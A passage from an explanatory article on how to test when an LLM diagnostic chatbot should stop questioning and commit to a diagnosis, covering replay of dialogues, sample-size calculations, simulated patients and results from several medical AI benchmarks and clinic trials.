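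The effect on clinicians depends on how many wrong diagnoses the check stops and how many right ones it withholds. In the most favourable example, which used Claude Opus 4.8, adding the reviewer to the rest of EVD-Harness reduced wrong diagnoses from 215 to 50 per 1,000 cases and raised correct ones from 775 to 865. It also raised unanswered cases from 10 to 85. At ten minutes each, the 75 additional handovers would take a clinician 12.5 hours, which seems worthwhile for 165 fewer wrong diagnoses.

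The same reviewer lowered accuracy on a set of diagnostic questions that gave all the information at once, so that no further evidence could arrive. For all five models, the full harness was 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the version without the reviewer. Feng and colleagues counted withheld answers as errors, so a clinic would recover some of these cases by handing them to clinicians, though this would add work. A strict review is therefore easier to justify early in a dialogue, when a rejected diagnosis leads to another question, than at the turn limit, when it leads straight to a clinician.

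Emergency advice shouldn't have to pass these checks, because doubt about whether chest pain comes from reflux or a heart attack can be a reason to send the patient to hospital.

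## How to test a stopping rule

Most published tests report how often a system's final diagnosis is right. Accuracy doesn't show whether the system stopped at the right time, because a lucky early guess counts the same as a correct diagnosis made after the sufficiency boundary, the point where the evidence singles out one diagnosis.

*DoC* shows how much final accuracy can hide. Its main test uses 60 transcripts of simulated ambulance call-outs, in which the crew asks the questions and the model only follows the conversation. After every two utterances, the model names a diagnosis or defers, and the conversation continues either way. The study can therefore score a model's first diagnosis separately from its diagnosis at the end. These three systems all use the same small LLM, Qwen3-1.7B:

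| System | First diagnosis right | Right with the complete dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5, trained on complete dialogues | 51.1% | 75.0% |
| Threshold of 0.5, trained on the last five stages of dialogues | 53.9% | 75.6% |
| Trained on examples of when to defer | 74.4% | 76.7% |

With the complete dialogue, the three systems differ by less than two percentage points, or about one patient in 60. But a live dialogue would end at the first diagnosis, and the two systems with a fixed threshold would then have left nearly half the patients with a wrong diagnosis or no diagnosis.

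An emergency medical technician also reviewed the final version of DoC on all 60 dialogues and rated its behaviour harmful in 20 and neutral in five. In 11 of these 25 cases, the main reason was a wrong diagnosis. In the other 14, it was bad timing, a failure to commit or a later change of diagnosis. The reviewer could see the correct answers, which may have influenced the ratings.

### What to record for each dialogue

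The record should allow someone else to work out why the questioning ended. For the chest-pain patient under MedClarify's thresholds, it might look like this:

| Item | Chest-pain patient |
|---|---|
| Criterion that ended the questioning | Confidence gap above 0.85 |
| Turn | 2, with a limit of 10 |
| Probabilities at that turn | Reflux 0.944, muscle strain 0.030, acute coronary syndrome 0.020, pulmonary embolism 0.005 |
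| Diagnosis given | Reflux |
| Final diagnosis | To add from the patient's chart |
| Dangerous diseases left unexamined | Acute coronary syndrome and pulmonary embolism |

The final diagnosis may take weeks to establish. In the AMIE clinic trial, Brodeur and colleagues took it from patients' charts eight weeks after the appointment. A clinician should list the dangerous diseases for each complaint before the test starts, because a list taken from the system's own differential would leave out any that the system missed.

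Each way an interview can end needs its own label. In CLIMB, Kesmen and colleagues use one field, `budget_exhausted`, for every interview in which the program had to request a final diagnosis. It covers both interviews that reached 20 questions and interviews that the program cut off because the model refused or gave an invalid reply three times in a row. An analyst has to check the turn count and the event log to tell these apart.

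### Splitting the results

Overall accuracy can hide a failing threshold, so results need to be split by the criterion that ended each dialogue. Suppose a system with a threshold of 0.95 questions 100 patients. It crosses the threshold for 60 of them and is right for 57, then guesses at the turn limit for the other 40 and is right for 20. Its overall accuracy is 77%, and its threshold works as intended because 95% of the diagnoses that crossed it are right. Another system with the same threshold could also reach 77% by being right for 48 of the 60 and 29 of the 40. Only 80% of the diagnoses that crossed its threshold would be right, so the threshold would be failing.

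A test should report urgent cases separately, because a correct diagnosis can still come too late. For these cases, it should count the turns before the system gives emergency advice and grade any error by the harm it could do. It should also report common and rare diseases separately, because cases of rare disease more often end in a forced guess or an abstention but are too few to affect the average much.

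Testing with different patient groups matters because some people answer less clearly than others, and a system may not become more cautious when answers are unclear, as MoBayes's results with confused patients showed.

### Replaying old dialogues

The easiest way to compare rules is to replay recorded dialogues. The designer takes the probabilities from each turn, applies a different threshold or turn limit, and notes where each dialogue would have ended and with what diagnosis. The designer can test dozens of combinations on one set of dialogues without questioning another patient.

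With a threshold of 0.85, the chest-pain dialogue would have ended after the first answer, when the probability of reflux reached 0.860. At 0.90, it would have ended after the second, when the probability reached 0.944. At 0.95, it would have continued, but the recording contains no third answer. Nobody asked whether the pain came on with exertion, so the replay can't show whether a stricter rule would have led the system to suspect acute coronary syndrome.

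Replay can therefore test rules that stop earlier than the original one, but not rules that stop later. Even for earlier stopping, the test is valid only if the system would have asked the same questions under the new rule. A chatbot told it has only five turns may ask different questions from one told it has 20.

Leaving out the dialogues that are too short doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining ones aren't typical. In the MedEVM benchmark, Qwen3 8B answered early in 1,041 of 1,050 cases, so at most nine were still running at the sufficiency boundary, where Feng and colleagues measured its confidence.

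*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same problem for any system that decides which information to collect. Some earlier studies simulated such systems on old patient records and blocked any request for information that the record lacked, while others filled the gaps with average values. Both methods bias the results. One remedy gives extra weight to patients whose records contain the information, so that they stand in for similar patients whose records don't.

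Suppose 100 patients with identical answers reach the threshold at turn 4. The system randomly picks 20 of them to ask more questions and stops for the other 80. Each of those 20 represents five of the 100, so if the extra answers correct a wrong diagnosis for two of the 20, asking all 100 more questions would correct an estimated ten diagnoses.

If the system had stopped for all 100, there would be no one to give extra weight to. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) makes the same point about measurement schedules, where reweighting can't recover the value of a measurement that the original schedule had no chance of collecting. An ordinary threshold creates this problem because it always stops at the same point in the same conversation. Before collecting the data, the designer has to make the system sometimes continue at random when it would otherwise stop.

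*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models pretrained on tabular data to estimate how well a questioning policy would perform when records are incomplete. This avoids the need to tune a new model for each dataset, but the estimates still depend on assumptions about answers that nobody collected. Von Kleist and colleagues also assume that collecting one piece of information doesn't change the others. That assumption can fail in conversation, since a patient who has just heard a question about heart attacks may describe the next symptom differently.

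A more direct solution is to record where the system would have stopped and then keep asking questions, as Kesmen and colleagues did in CLIMB. The designer can then use the recorded dialogues to test any rule that stops within the 20 questions. This is easy with simulated patients. Extra questions take up real patients' time, so it makes sense to ask only a random share of them to continue, and to leave out anyone who may need urgent care.

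DoC and MedEVM avoid the missing answers in another way, by presenting the evidence in an order the model can't change. In DoC, the conversation continues after the model commits. In MedEVM, a diagnosis ends the case, but the remaining observations are already recorded, so a designer can run a stricter rule on the same case. Both are therefore good tests of when to commit, but they can't test a complete questioning system because the model doesn't choose what to ask.

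### How many patients a test needs

A threshold of 0.97 should allow at most 3% of committed diagnoses to be wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect result can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system makes no mistakes in 50 committed cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 5.8%, so it could still make almost twice as many errors as the threshold allows. With 100 cases, the limit is 3.0%. At a threshold of 0.95, the best version of MoBayes committed to a diagnosis for 29 of the 50 patients in its tuning set and was wrong once, which is compatible with an error rate of about 15%.

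Each error in the test raises the number of cases needed to show that the rate is below 3%:

| Errors in the test | Committed cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 157 |
| 2 | 208 |
| 3 | 257 |

A good system can easily fail a test of the minimum size. If its true error rate is 1.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 99 cases without an error. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a test of roughly 600 committed cases that allows up to 11 errors.

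These figures count only dialogues that ended at the threshold. If the system commits for 64% of patients, the test needs about 155 patients to produce 99 committed cases. The cases must also be separate from the ones used to choose the threshold, because those will tend to make the threshold look better than it is. Running the same 50 simulated patients ten times doesn't produce 500 independent cases.

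Dangerous diseases require much larger tests. To show that a system misses fewer than 3% of patients with acute coronary syndrome, a study would need at least 99 patients who have it, and the system would have to miss none of them. Winkler and colleagues cite a rate of 3.6% among primary care patients with chest pain, so the study would have to recruit about 2,750 such patients. A smaller study could include a higher proportion of patients with the disease, but it would then need to adjust its overall error rate to reflect the proportion in an ordinary clinic.

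### What simulated patients can test

Simulated patients let a designer run the same case through two stopping rules, continue the dialogue after the system has committed to a diagnosis, and include as many rare diseases as the test needs. But the simulator's mistakes can affect when the system stops. Before choosing an LLM to play the patient in CLIMB, Kesmen and colleagues asked candidate models about symptoms that were present in or absent from the record. The model they chose answered all 30 questions about present symptoms correctly, but only 25 of the 30 about absent ones. An invented symptom can push a wrong diagnosis over the threshold, as happened in many of MoBayes's errors.

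The simulator can also reveal too much. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* instructs its simulator not to disclose the diagnosis, even if the doctor model asks for it directly. Without that rule, a system could stop early because the simulator had told it the diagnosis, without having gathered the evidence for it.

*MedRoundsQA* turns 1,387 exam cases into structured records of up to 24 details and has an LLM play each patient. It measures what a model loses in conversation by subtracting its accuracy after up to 20 turns from its accuracy with the complete record:

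| Model | Complete record | Conversation | Loss | Dialogues that ended before turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 30.1 points | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 35.9 points | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 38.8 points | 45% |
| Phi-4 | 33.2% | 19.8% | 13.4 points | 85% |

Across 15 models, the loss in accuracy ranged from 13 to 39 points. A small loss isn't necessarily a good result. Phi-4 lost the least, but its accuracy was low to begin with. Kimi-K2.5 lost 30 points and was still the most accurate in conversation.

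The loss also combines the effects of poor questions, misused answers and bad timing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the largest losses even though it was the least likely of the 15 to stop before the limit, so early stopping can't be the whole explanation. A test of the stopping rule alone would have to compare the diagnosis at the stop with the one the same system reaches after more questions.

The benchmark also gives the same case to patients with different personas. The least educated patient can't read and describes symptoms in short, simple sentences, while the most educated has medical training. Models were about 7 to 8 percentage points more accurate with the most educated patients than with the least educated.

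Part of that difference may arise because the prompts for the two most educated personas let the patient suggest possible diagnoses, even though the general instructions forbid medical conclusions. The method is still useful for testing a stopping rule. If the answers become vaguer while the facts stay the same, a good system should ask more questions or abstain more often.

Real people can change the results much more than a persona does. *MedRoundsQA* cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants. LLMs alone identified the condition in 94.9% of the medical scenarios, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

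### A prospective test with dizzy patients

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics*, tested a chatbot on 176 patients with dizziness or vertigo at five Chinese hospitals. A nurse read out the questions from DeepSeek-R1 and typed in the patients' answers. The specialists who made the final diagnosis didn't see the chatbot's conclusion and could also use examinations and test results.

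The chatbot's described procedure included no probability threshold. Its prompt required it to ask one question at a time, collect certain facts and finish with a definite diagnosis. The system would flag any conversation that passed 30 turns without a diagnosis, but none did. The interviews took a median of 12 turns (range 7 to 25) and nine minutes. The chatbot therefore ended the interviews itself, and the results can't show whether it should have stopped sooner or later.

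The chatbot's diagnosis matched the specialist's for 140 patients, or 79.5%. A second specialist reviewed the records of 40 patients and agreed with the first on 35, so some of the mismatches may reflect uncertainty in the reference diagnosis rather than mistakes by the chatbot.

The main analysis leaves out 14 patients for whom the specialist's diagnosis was only probable or undetermined. The chatbot gave all of them a definite diagnosis because it had no option to defer. These patients are especially relevant to testing a stopping rule because deferring may have been the right outcome. Counting all 14 as failures would lower the chatbot's score to 73.7%.

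The results by disease show why a test should also group patients by the diagnosis they received. The chatbot recognised 43 of 44 patients with benign paroxysmal positional vertigo (BPPV), a common inner-ear condition in which head movements trigger brief dizziness. But it also diagnosed BPPV in at least 12 patients who had something else, so at most 78% of its BPPV diagnoses were right. A probability threshold is meant to control the share of diagnoses that are right, not the share of BPPV patients that the system recognises.

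Accuracy at the five hospitals ranged from 62.7% to 88.9%. Differences in the patients' diseases explained only part of this variation. For one chronic form of dizziness, the chatbot was right for all eight patients at the coordinating hospital and for nine of 18 at the hospital with the lowest accuracy. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to check a threshold at each hospital before relying on it.

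None of the 36 errors involved mistaking a life-threatening cause or a brain disorder for a harmless condition. This is very weak evidence of safety, because only one patient had vertigo classed as nonperipheral, meaning it came from outside the inner ear and its nerve. By the formula above, zero misses in one case is consistent with a miss rate as high as 95%.

The AMIE clinic trial tested safety more directly. Supervising physicians could stop a conversation for four reasons: an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, severe distress caused by the chatbot, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient. They stopped none of the 100 conversations, which is compatible with a stop rate of up to 3%. That limit applies only to similar patients. The trial required a single main complaint and a device other than a phone, and it excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints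 and emergencies.

Lu and colleagues recommend documenting the model and prompt versions, because an LLM's behaviour can change over time. The same record should include the thresholds. If a hospital raises its threshold from 0.90 to 0.97 after release, it needs new dialogues to test the change, because the old ones ended before the extra questions that the higher threshold would prompt.
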